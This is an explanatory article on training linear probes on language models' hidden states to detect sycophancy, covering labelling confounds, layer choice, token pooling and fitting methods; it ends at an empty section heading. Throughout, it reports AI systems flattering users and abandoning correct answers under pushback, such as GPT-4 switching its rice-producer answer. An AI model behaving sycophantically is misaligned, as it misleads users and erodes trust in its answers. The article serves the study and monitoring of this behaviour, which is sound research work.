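# Linear probes for sycophancy in language models: reading AUROC against chance and baselines

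## Sycophancy, hidden states and linear probes

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, to distinguish sycophantic replies from others. They usually report the probe's success as an AUROC, the probability that a random sycophantic example scores above a random non-sycophantic one. Scores unrelated to sycophancy give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. How impressive an AUROC of 0.8 is depends on how well simpler methods do on the same examples, and that comparison doesn't settle what the result shows about the model.

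### What counts as sycophancy

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user says they believe 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model replies that the user is brilliant and that 18 − 12 is 5. This counts as sycophancy only if the same model answers 6 when the user asks the question without offering an opinion, because otherwise the model may just be bad at subtraction.

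Sycophantic agreement usually means that a model agrees with a user's false claim although it answers correctly when not pressed. In genuine agreement, the user is right and the model agrees. The user can also apply pressure after the model has answered. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) records an exchange in which GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user doubted the answer and asked whether it was sure, GPT-4 apologised and switched to India.

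Sycophancy on matters of opinion is harder to measure because there is no correct answer. Researchers compare the model's reply with its reply when the user shows no preference. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as whether Luna is the better name for a cat. When the user added that they had chosen Luna, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

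Praise, such as calling the user brilliant or complimenting their work, can accompany a right answer as easily as a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants judged a poem or an argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.

Researchers have studied some of these kinds of sycophancy more than others. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found 44 that covered open capitulation on checkable claims, 30 that covered opinions and 12 that covered praise of the user's abilities, character or work. It also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% called sycophancy a significant problem, though they disagreed a good deal about which behaviours qualify. A model's ranking can reverse depending on the kind of sycophancy measured. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark of factual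 rebuttals, but as the least on another built on social validation. Likewise, a probe trained on false arithmetic will not necessarily detect flattery.

Current models are sycophantic fairly often, at least when people ask for advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and the paper found no significant trend since 2024.

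The rate of sycophancy varies much more on factual questions, which affects how many training examples are available. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) covers three small open models of the kind researchers usually probe. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its answer on 32.8% of the screened questions in response to at least one wrong opinion from the user. Gemma-2-9B-it changed its answer on 0.8% in response to pushback without content, which left twelve usable examples.

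### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector that the model computes for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

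Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it, in two steps:

h′ = h + Attn(LN(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(LN(h′))

Here h is the hidden state entering the layer, and LN is a rescaling that keeps the numbers in a manageable range. Attn, the attention step, brings in information from earlier tokens. MLP is a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Every layer only adds to the hidden state, so each token has one running vector, called the residual stream, that goes from the first layer to the last. What an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the final state at the last token.

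Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the end of the user's message reflects the whole message but none of the reply. The hidden state at the end of the reply reflects both.

### The probe

A linear probe multiplies each entry of a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

The total is the probe score, and a higher score indicates more sycophancy. To get a yes or no, the user of the probe sets a threshold and flags everything above it. For example, if hidden states had only three entries and the weights were (0.5, −1, 2), the hidden state (2, 1, 0.5) would score 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and be flagged at a threshold of 0.4. Fitting the probe means finding weights that give labelled sycophantic examples high scores and the others low ones. It does not change the language model.

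The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score measures how far a hidden state lies along it. Researchers deliberately use a probe this simple because a large classifier could compute for itself that 18 − 12 is not 5, and its success would then be weak evidence about the model under study. A weighted sum can compute very little, so if it succeeds, the model must already have represented the information, or something closely correlated with it, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

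### Why look inside

One reason to use a probe, even though the reply itself can be read, is cost. The common alternative is to have a second language model judge each reply. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Papadatos and Freedman paid about $0.04 per query to use GPT-4 as a judge, or $300 for a single experiment. The judge was also noisy. When asked which of two comments on a poem was more positive, it changed its answer in 17.5% of cases after the order was swapped. A probe needs only one multiplication per entry of the hidden state, which the model has already computed. However, it requires access to the hidden state, which outsiders do not have for closed models.

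Vennemeyer and colleagues note that the residual stream carries signals about tokens the model is likely to produce next. A probe at the end of the user's message could therefore in principle flag a sycophantic reply before the model starts writing it.

The remaining reason concerns understanding more than monitoring. A reply that says 5 looks the same whether the model has no trace of the right answer or has computed 6 and deferred to the user. Hidden states might distinguish these cases, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that sycophantic and genuine agreement separate in the middle layers. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) report that a classifier reading only the text identified which of three proposed modes of sycophancy was present with 57.8% accuracy, while the hidden states were perfectly linearly separable by mode from layer 14 onward. Perfect separation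 is less impressive if it holds only on the examples used for fitting, because a linear classifier with thousands of weights can separate a small set under almost any labeling.

### From image networks to reward models

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name "probes" for linear classifiers trained separately on the output of each layer of an image-classification network. They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, which take readings without affecting it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error on new images fell almost continuously from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

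That result is possible even though no layer can contain more information about the image than the layer before it, because the information becomes easier to use with depth. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a print-out of the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but nobody could read them in time to escape the lion. A linear probe measures only information that a linear classifier can read, so it can miss information that is present in another form.

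Eight years later, Papadatos and Freedman applied a probe to a reward model to counter sycophancy. A reward model is a second network that developers train to predict which replies people will prefer and then use to train the assistant. Reward models can favour sycophancy because people do. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply human raters chose.

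Papadatos and Freedman assembled 398 labelled examples from four sources. One source was survey questions, where agreeing with the user always counted as sycophantic, and a probe trained on it alone gave any agreement a positive score. They therefore added movie reviews where the user states whether the review is positive or negative, and labelled the assistant's answer sycophantic only if both user and assistant were wrong. The other two sources were open-ended questions and comments on poems. At layer 16 the probe classified 94% of the test examples correctly.

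They then subtracted the probe score from the reward:

new reward = R − λS

R is the original reward, S the probe score and λ a constant that sets the size of the penalty. In the experiment, a language model wrote up to 32 comments on a poem, and the one with the highest reward was kept. The measure of sycophancy was how much more often the comment turned positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. Choosing among more comments widened this gap with the original reward from UltraRM, a reward model built on Llama 2, but narrowed it with the new reward. With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model, the gap narrowed even without the penalty, and the penalty narrowed it further.

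The change in behaviour is stronger evidence than the 94% figure. That figure comes from about 80 test examples, and Papadatos and Freedman chose the layer partly by its score on those same examples, so it is probably somewhat inflated. In the poem data, the sycophantic comments were positive or negative and the others were more neutral, so a classifier given only the text might also have told them apart. The hidden states came from the reward model as it read a finished reply, so they are not direct evidence of what happens inside a model while it is writing one.

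### Four claims a probe result can support

Researchers use probe results to argue for quite different conclusions, and evidence for one often leaves the others open.

The most modest conclusion is that the probe's scores rank sycophantic replies above the rest. An AUROC on new examples supports this directly if it beats chance and simpler methods. This may be enough for someone who wants a monitor that takes little compute. But a probe can rank replies well by detecting something other than sycophancy. If every agreeing reply in the test set is sycophantic, a probe that responds only to agreement will get a perfect score.

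Sycophancy is linearly decodable if a weighted sum of the hidden states' values recovers sycophancy itself, rather than agreement or a warm tone. Showing this requires comparisons that hold agreement and tone fixed, such as sycophantic against genuine agreement. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that such claims are well defined only for a particular model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. A claim about layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B on a given set of arithmetic questions is specific enough to test, unlike the claim that "Llama represents sycophancy".

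A probe can decode information from a model's hidden states that plays no part in the model's reply. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network with random weights on handwritten digits, and its layers still cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The network could not yet classify digits, so it can hardly have been using the information the probe decoded. To show that a model uses a representation, researchers have to intervene. In steering, they add a direction to the hidden states while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes.

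A probe's failure to find a representation is not enough to conclude that the model lacks it. Lee and colleagues describe work on a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello, where linear probes for black and white discs reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes for "mine" and "yours", defined relative to the player to move, reached 99%. The model had encoded the board, but the researchers had been using the wrong labels. To argue that a representation is absent, one has to show that the same set-up would have found it if it existed. This takes enough examples, a search across layers and labels, and a positive control, meaning a test of the same set-up on a signal known to be present.

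## Choosing and labelling the examples

A probe learns whatever separates the examples labelled sycophantic from the others, so the choice of the others matters as much as the choice of the sycophantic ones. On factual questions there are four kinds of exchange to choose from:

| | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | Genuine agreement | Mistaken disagreement |
| User is wrong | **Sycophantic agreement** | Correction |

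Agreeing with a wrong user counts as sycophantic only if the model knows the right answer.

### What the comparison class teaches the probe

If every non-sycophantic example corrects the user, a probe can succeed by detecting agreement, as Papadatos and Freedman's probe did on survey questions alone. Such a probe will also flag a model that correctly agrees with a user that 18 − 12 is 6.

If the comparison class contains only examples where the model rightly agrees with the user, the model agrees in every example of both classes, and the probe can succeed by detecting that the user is wrong. Such a probe may label a response as sycophantic even when it corrects the user's arithmetic.

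If the comparison class includes both genuine agreements and corrections, a probe cannot identify sycophantic agreements just by detecting agreement or just by detecting that the user is wrong. It could still identify them perfectly by detecting false replies, because the model's reply is false in every sycophantic agreement and true in every genuine agreement and correction. Adding mistaken disagreements to the comparison class prevents this, because in those the reply is false but the user is right. Models seldom contradict a correct user on questions they otherwise answer correctly, so researchers generally have to write these replies themselves.

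A probe trained on all four cells may still not find a single signal for sycophancy. It could add one point for agreement and one for a false reply, so that sycophantic agreement scores 2, genuine agreement and mistaken disagreement score 1, and corrections score 0. A linear probe can do this addition if the hidden state represents agreement and falsehood separately. Sycophancy would then be linearly decodable, and the probe might make a good monitor, even if the model had no dedicated representation of sycophancy.

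The mix of examples within each class also matters. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on 1,368 examples per class. They made 29% of the comparison class genuine agreements, so that a probe that had learned only to detect agreement would get those wrong. The rest were corrections, so such a probe would still rank most pairs correctly. All the comparison replies were also true, so a probe that detected only falsehood would have separated the classes. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not measure AUROC on sycophantic against genuine agreements alone, and that their results may partly reflect replies echoing the user.

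### Checking that the model knows the answer

Vennemeyer and colleagues keep a question only if the model reliably answers it when the user offers no opinion. They apply two tests. One compares the log-probability of the right answer y* with that of the most probable alternative y′:

Δ = log p(y*) − log p(y′) ≥ 1

One test requires the right answer to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the most probable wrong answer. The other samples 50 answers from the model's distribution and requires at least 80% of them to be right.

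A looser rule counts only changes from a correct to an incorrect answer, as *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) does. But the correct answer may have been a lucky guess, which the model has little reason to keep. *BASIL* (2025) also points out that a user's opinion can be valid evidence, in which case changing the answer may be a rational update. If a model is only slightly more confident in Kyrgyzstan than in Kazakhstan, deferring to a geography professor who says Kazakhstan is reasonable.

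The strict check removes most such cases, but it also keeps the questions on which the model is least likely to give in. Qwen3-30B, the main model Vennemeyer and colleagues studied, showed almost no sycophantic agreement on the filtered questions without steering, so any sycophantic examples had to come from somewhere else.

### Written replies and the model's own replies

Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore wrote the replies from templates and recorded the hidden states as the model processed them. This fills all four cells in equal numbers and lets researchers vary one thing at a time. For example, they can pair a sycophantic agreement with a correction that answers the same user message, so that only the reply differs. They can also pair it with a mistaken disagreement that uses the same reply, "18 − 12 = 5", so that only the user's claim differs.

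Bajwa and Poesio call a label content-defined if the replies differ and context-defined if only the preceding text differs. The words of the reply cannot reveal a context-defined label. A probe trained on one kind of label does not necessarily work on the other. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes, trained on context-defined pairs, mostly scored above 0.95 AUROC on a new context-defined test set, but the best reached only 0.706 on a content-defined one.

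The drawback of prewritten replies is that the model processes sycophantic text but doesn't generate it. A model that can correctly compute 18 − 12 as 6 will assign "5" a low probability, and its hidden states may reflect that low probability or the error more than any deference to the user.

Examples can also be made by putting pressure on the model and labelling how it responds. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a set-up that repeats the model's earlier answer word for word, adds one of nine lines of pressure and asks again. A tenth condition leaves out the pressure. This control matters because models sometimes change their answers simply because they are asked twice, which is not sycophancy.

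A model's own replies seem to be harder to classify in advance than pre-written ones. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) probed four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Accuracy was only 55–68% at the end of the prompt and rose by 8 to 18 percentage points at a later passage associated with the model's turn towards the user's answer. The whole gap can't be attributed to who wrote the replies, because the tasks also differ greatly from templated arithmetic. Still, a probe that scores well on pre-written replies may not be able to predict sycophancy before a model answers. Natural examples can also be scarce; Gemma-2-9B-it produced only twelve.

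### Where sycophantic and genuine agreement separate

Vennemeyer and colleagues' written replies cover nine datasets. One has 8,000 arithmetic items. The other eight have about 4,000 items each and cover cities and countries, Spanish translations, number comparisons and general claims. The researchers also varied praise independently of agreement. They introduced the user as a professor of the subject, so calling the user brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 is clearly excessive. Control phrases such as "perfectly adequate" resemble praise in form but don't flatter the user.

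The probe's direction for each behaviour was the average hidden state of the examples that show that behaviour minus the average of all the others. On arithmetic, these directions separated sycophantic from genuine agreement with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 of Qwen3-30B, and the AUROC exceeded 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. Praise was separable by layer 8.

In Llama-3.3-70B, the early layers represent whether the reply agrees with the user, but only later layers represent whether that agreement is warranted. In early layers, the method recognised 19,958 of 20,000 disagreements, but it labelled 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements as genuine and 5,072 of 10,000 genuine agreements as sycophantic. In late layers, it correctly classified 9,251 of the sycophantic agreements and 9,421 of the genuine ones.

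The directions change across layers in the same way. Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, fell to 0.07 by layer 25, and partly recovered from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

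Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the behaviours have distinct representations. But two general signals, one for agreement and one for a false reply, would produce much the same geometry. Write each cell as a pair (agreement, falsehood): sycophantic agreement is (1, 1), genuine agreement (1, 0), correction (0, 0) and mistaken disagreement (0, 1). With equal numbers in each cell, subtracting the average of the other three gives

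sycophantic agreement: (2/3, 2/3)

genuine agreement: (2/3, −2/3)

These directions are perpendicular if the two signals are independent and equally strong, and they coincide if an early layer carries only the agreement signal. So the results show that later layers distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement, but not whether those layers use a signal specific to sycophancy.

Steering along the directions changes what the model writes. The table gives the change in the targeted behaviour in percentage points, averaged across layers, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

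| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

This answers part of the worry about written replies, since a direction found while the model was reading sycophancy also makes it write sycophantic replies. It does not rule out the two general signals, one for agreement and one for falsehood. Pushing the model towards both favours the user's answer when the user is wrong, but when the user is right the two pushes oppose each other, and genuine agreement could stay about the same.

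Vennemeyer and colleagues got similar results when they removed directions from the hidden states. Removing the directions for sycophantic agreement lowered the AUROC for detecting it to between 0.44 and 0.55. Removing those for praise made no difference, and removing those for genuine agreement lowered the AUROC mainly in the first ten layers.

Selectivity was weaker on less artificial data. On 2,451 questions about common misconceptions, without a knowledge check, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed any other. On a benchmark of longer conversations, with directions newly computed for it, the same kind of steering made the model give way 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. The number of times the model reversed its position rose by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively, so steering was hardly selective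 on that measure.

### Labelling the prompt or the behaviour

Some labels describe the prompt rather than the model's response. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), for instance, the sycophantic class consists of prompts in which the user is wrong, whether or not the model agrees. A probe trained on such labels can succeed by detecting the user's error, even if the model is about to correct it.

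Instructions in the prompt can be even easier for a probe to detect. Jain and colleagues produced their three modes of sycophancy by giving the model a persona in its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. They found that adding a persona shifted the hidden states by a large constant amount. To check that their probe was not just detecting the instructions, they tested scenarios without a persona. The modes remained separable with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% at layer 22. This rules out the persona's wording as the only cue, though scenarios designed to bring out different modes may still differ in topic or phrasing.

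Labelling examples by the model's behaviour avoids some of these problems. Researchers can use only prompts in which the user is wrong, and compare the cases where the model gives way with those where it doesn't. The questions in the two groups may still differ in difficulty, so the probe could learn to detect low confidence. Comparing repeated samples from the same prompt removes this difference, but only works for hidden states within the reply. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same for every sample, so a probe there can at best predict how often the model will give way.

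Repeated sampling also gives a better label. A model that gives way on 20% of attempts will appear never to give way if researchers record only its most probable reply. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, drew 20 replies per question for this reason.

Labels also have to specify the kind of sycophancy. For example, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) treats factual and opinion sycophancy as separate subtypes.

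### When the wording of the pressure leaks into the label

Gupta and colleagues examined SycEval, a benchmark in which a scripted user objects to the model's answer, and found two features of the script that change the results. SycEval had reported that models defer to the user more often when the objection comes before their answer than when it comes after. But at the two mildest of its four levels of pressure, the user names an alternative answer only in the early objection, and in the late one just says they think the model is wrong.

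The experiment added the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that adopted the user's answer by 14 to 49 percentage points across five combinations of model and task format. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five combinations.

The other feature is the position of the formatting instruction, such as a request to reply with a single letter. Moving it from the objection to the original question raised the rate of giving way by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B, on the same 36 questions. The difference between the models was significant under Gupta and colleagues' preferred correction for multiple tests (p = 0.0059), but not under a stricter one covering all 41 comparisons. In SycEval's free-form format, moving the instruction without rewording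 it lowered the rate by 5.1 points in Llama-3.1-8B and had no detectable effect in Qwen3-4B.

The features that Gupta and colleagues examined in their benchmark audit can also spoil a probe's training data. Llama-3.1-8B gave way on multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly 29.3% of the time when the objection named no answer and 59.2% when it named one. If researchers used equal numbers of the two prompts and labelled each reply by whether the model gave way, 67% of the sycophantic examples would contain a named answer, against 37% of the others. A probe that detected only the named answer would get an AUROC of about 0.65, counting ties as half, even though it detected nothing about how the model responds to pressure.

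The position of the instruction can change the form of the reply. Llama-3.1-8B's median reply was one character long when the instruction was in the objection and 284 characters when it was in the question. If more of the sycophantic examples come from one placement, a probe can learn to tell the classes apart by reply length.

The remedy is to use the same script for both classes, or at least to compare them within each script. Gupta and colleagues also recommend counting changes to a wrong answer separately from changes to a right one. Labelling every change after an objection as sycophantic would put valid corrections in the same class as changes from a right answer to a wrong one. In Llama-3.1-8B, naming an answer raised changes to a right answer from 44.2% to 96.0%.

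### Checking an AI judge's labels

Researchers can score multiple-choice answers by exact match, but they usually use an AI judge to label free-form replies. Gupta and colleagues had four people label 48 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On complete replies, the judge agreed with the annotators' majority label at κ = 0.70, slightly better than the annotators agreed with one another (0.63). On replies cut off by the length limit, even the annotators barely agreed (0.14), so those replies are better left out of a training set.

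When the judge disagreed with the majority, it nearly always marked a correct reply as incorrect. This bias largely cancels when researchers compare two conditions that share it, but not when they use the judge's verdicts to label a probe's training data. Some replies in which the model kept its correct answer would then be labelled sycophantic, and the probe might learn whatever features of a reply cause the judge's errors.

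A judge that gives consistent scores still needs this kind of check. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that its judge ranked replies in nearly the same order at three randomness settings, but a judge that reliably mistook enthusiasm for sycophancy would also rank replies consistently.

### Graded labels and an early signal

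If replies are labelled only as sycophantic or not, one that mildly humours the user gets the same label as one that grovels. To capture the difference, Bohacek and colleagues started from prompts in which users describe themselves and their views and then ask a multiple-choice question. A model wrote a neutral reply, then rewrote it in three successive steps to be more sycophantic and, separately, in three steps to be more rejecting. This gave seven levels, from −3 to +3. For detection, they used the two extremes and the neutral replies as three classes.

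They passed the hidden states at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each state as a long list of features, most of them zero. They kept the features whose average strength rose steadily from neutral towards either extreme. Their best linear classifier on these features classified 98.3% of test replies correctly and was at least as accurate on three sets of new topics. A classifier without this feature selection also reached 98.3% on the original data but fell to between 90.0% and 96.7% on the new topics. Setting selected features to zero while the model ran gave a sycophancy score of 0.33 (lower is better), which matched the best anti-sycophancy prompt and beat an earlier steering method's 0.43.

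Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, matched the labels in at most 63.9% of cases. This probably understates the judge's ability, because it was told to treat sycophancy as validating the user's premise, whereas the labels were based on which rewriting instruction the model had followed. A related AI judge gave the supposedly neutral replies an average score of 6.0 on a scale from −10 to +10 (most sycophantic).

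Bohacek and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on the residual stream at eleven layers. Accuracy was already 0.953 at layer 5 and stayed between 0.945 and 0.973 through layer 29. Guessing among the three equally sized classes would give one third. In the models that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested, the early layers did not yet distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement. Layer 5 is therefore unlikely to represent whether a reply defers to the user against the model's better knowledge.

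Tone is a more likely explanation. The rewriting instruction was to add more enthusiasm and compliments while keeping the core information. On a scale from 0 to 4, a judge rated flattery at 0.0 for the strongest rejections, 1.2 for neutral replies and 4.0 for all three sycophantic levels. Conformity to the user's beliefs was 0.32 for the strongest rejections and 1.56 for neutral replies, but only 0.96 for the most sycophantic replies. One of the most sycophantic replies greets its user as "MOST SUPREME AND EXQUISITE LIAM". Capitals and superlatives are present in the tokens themselves, so a probe can find them with little of the model's later processing.

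The selected features fit this explanation. Their combined strength had a rank correlation of 0.75 with flattery and only 0.03 with conformity to the user's beliefs. Bohacek and colleagues argue that the features track sycophancy and not surface confounds, because they correlate with flattery, eagerness and positive sentiment much more strongly than random features do. Their argument is reasonable if the probe is meant to detect flattery, but it is no evidence that the probe can detect agreement with a false claim. The paper also doesn't include a classifier trained only on the words of the replies, which would show how much of the 0.953 requires hidden states.

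## Choosing the activations and fitting the probe

Once the examples are labeled, the probe's builder must choose which tokens and layer to read, how to combine the activations from several tokens into one vector, and how to compute the weights. They also need to set test data aside before making any of these choices. Bajwa and Poesio are a useful example because they trained five versions of a sycophancy probe on the same data from Llama-3.1-8B.

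### Reading before or after the reply

A probe on the last token before the reply predicts whether the model is about to be sycophantic, while a probe on the reply detects sycophancy in text already written. A probe on the reply is enough for auditing stored conversations or for penalising finished replies when choosing among them, as Papadatos and Freedman did. Stopping a sycophantic reply before the model writes it requires a probe on the token before the reply.

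Prediction is harder, partly because the hidden state before a randomly sampled reply shows at best how likely the model is to give way. Suppose a model gives way 80% of the time on half the prompts and 20% of the time on the other half. Even the best possible probe, one that always identified the right half, would rank 64% of pairs correctly and tie on another 32%, for an AUROC of 0.80.

Always taking the most probable next token removes this ceiling, because the prompt then determines the reply. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, did this with eight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The model answered a trivia question, the user objected, and the probe read the last token before the model's second reply. An example counted as sycophantic if the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The AUROC was 0.778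 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.720 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.710 for Llama-3.1-8B, and between 0.569 and 0.678 for the five smaller models. These figures come from each model's best layer, so they are probably a little too high.

The label and the hidden state should also come from the same version of the model. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran a model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, about one label in ten changed.

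For recognition, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* uses the activations at the marker that ends the conversation's final turn. These activations reflect everything before the marker, including the conversation's length, so the researchers first trimmed the data until both classes had the same average length.

Some probes read unfinished replies. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) gives every token of a reply the label of the whole turn and tests probes at early positions. *Sycophantic Anchors* trains a separate probe at each of the 30 positions leading up to the end of a sentence that commits the model to the user's wrong answer. Accuracy rose five to eight times faster over the last five tokens than over the first five. *Sycophantic Anchors* concludes that the prompt does not determine whether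 the model will be sycophantic. But the replies were sampled, so even a perfect probe at the end of the prompt might have scored well below 100% accuracy.

### The layer and the component

Most probes use activations from the residual stream. To find out where the information comes from, researchers can also probe the attention and MLP outputs separately, as *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* does, or probe the outputs of single attention heads.

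The best layer is hard to guess, so researchers usually try many. Bajwa and Poesio used five-fold cross-validation, which needs only the training data. They divided those data into five parts, fitted a probe on four, computed its AUROC on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. They did this at all 32 layers and chose the earliest layer with the highest average AUROC. This was layer 19 for sycophancy, with an average AUROC of 0.940, and layer 12 for deception. They suggest that sycophancy needs more layers because the model has to combine the reply's stance with the truth of the user's claim. This fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that sycophantic and genuine agreement separate only in the middle layers.

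To save computation, they ran this search with only one of their five probes. They acknowledge that the layer that suits that probe best may not be ideal for the other four.

Other studies consider fewer layers. Bohacek and colleagues read only layer 19 of the same model because no other layer had a public sparse autoencoder. *Sycophantic Anchors* searches only the last quarter of each model's layers, which leaves out the middle ones.

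### Combining several tokens

A reply has many tokens, and a probe needs one vector. If h₁ to h_T are the hidden states of the tokens to be read, the common options are

last token: x = h_T

mean: x = (h₁ + … + h_T) / T

attention: x = a₁h₁ + … + a_T h_T, where a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s)

Attention pooling adds a vector q, trained together with the probe's weights, that lets the probe rely more on informative tokens.

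The best way to combine activations across tokens depends on where in the text the evidence is. In Bajwa and Poesio's data, a typical pair of replies to the same false claim is "I think 18 − 12 = 5" and "I think 18 − 12 = 6". The hidden states of the two replies are identical up to the answer, since no token attends to later ones. The probe reads eleven tokens of each reply. Averaging them divides the difference by eleven and mixes in variation from the numbers in the question. The last token comes just after the answer, so using it alone avoids diluting the difference. Attention pooling can learn which tokens to weight, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the answer token.

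Bajwa and Poesio found the reverse when they trained probes to tell whether a user's situation was high-stakes, which can depend on any part of the message. Switching from the last token to the mean raised the AUROC on held-out examples from 0.885 to 0.962 with one way of computing the weights and from 0.968 to 0.993 with the other. Natural sycophantic replies are longer and less uniform than the templates, so reading only the last token may work less well on them.

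### Two ways to compute the weights

The simplest method is the one Vennemeyer and colleagues used, the average hidden state of the sycophantic examples minus the average of the others:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probe score is then w·x. This mean-difference probe has no settings to tune, and with matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of each pair share.

Logistic regression instead searches for weights that predict the labels. With yᵢ = +1 for sycophantic examples and −1 for the others, it minimises

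Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is small when every example's score has the right sign and is well away from zero. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The constant b shifts all the scores equally, so it doesn't affect AUROC.

Unlike a mean-difference probe, logistic regression can cancel out irrelevant variation. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is s + t, where s is +1 for sycophantic replies and −1 for others, and t depends on the topic and varies a lot. A second entry is t. The averages of the two classes differ only in the first entry, so the mean-difference probe uses s + t and gets a noisy score. Logistic regression can subtract the second entry from the first to recover s.

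It needs enough examples to find such cancellations reliably. With few examples, it can mistake accidental patterns for real ones, and the mean difference is often the safer choice. An intermediate method, which Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, describe but did not test, multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ:

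w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

This also cancels shared variation. But for hidden states with 4,096 entries, Σ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. With fewer than 4,096 examples, it has no inverse unless one adds a correction.

### Why the penalty matters

Bajwa and Poesio fitted 4,096 weights to 2,736 training examples, 1,368 per class. Reproducing the labels exactly means solving 2,736 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which is nearly always possible, even if the labels are random. We therefore learn nothing from a perfect score on the training data. Infinitely many sets of weights achieve it, and they can give very different predictions on new examples.

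If the classes can be perfectly separated, logistic regression without a penalty has no best set of weights, because scaling up any weights that separate them always lowers the loss. An example with a margin of 1 adds 0.313 to the loss. Doubling all the weights reduces this to 0.127, and multiplying them by ten reduces it to 0.00005. The fitted probe therefore depends on when the software stops.

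The penalty gives the problem a single solution. It also reduces the probe's reliance on tiny differences between the classes, which would need large weights to affect the score. As λ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference, provided the classes are equal in size, and as λ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the direction that separates the training examples by the widest margin. Choosing λ is therefore partly a choice between the two methods, and cross-validation is the best way to make it. Bajwa and Poesio instead copied λ = 10 from earlier work on deception. They first rescaled every entry to have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise the penalty would be greater for entries with small values.

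### Five probes on the same replies

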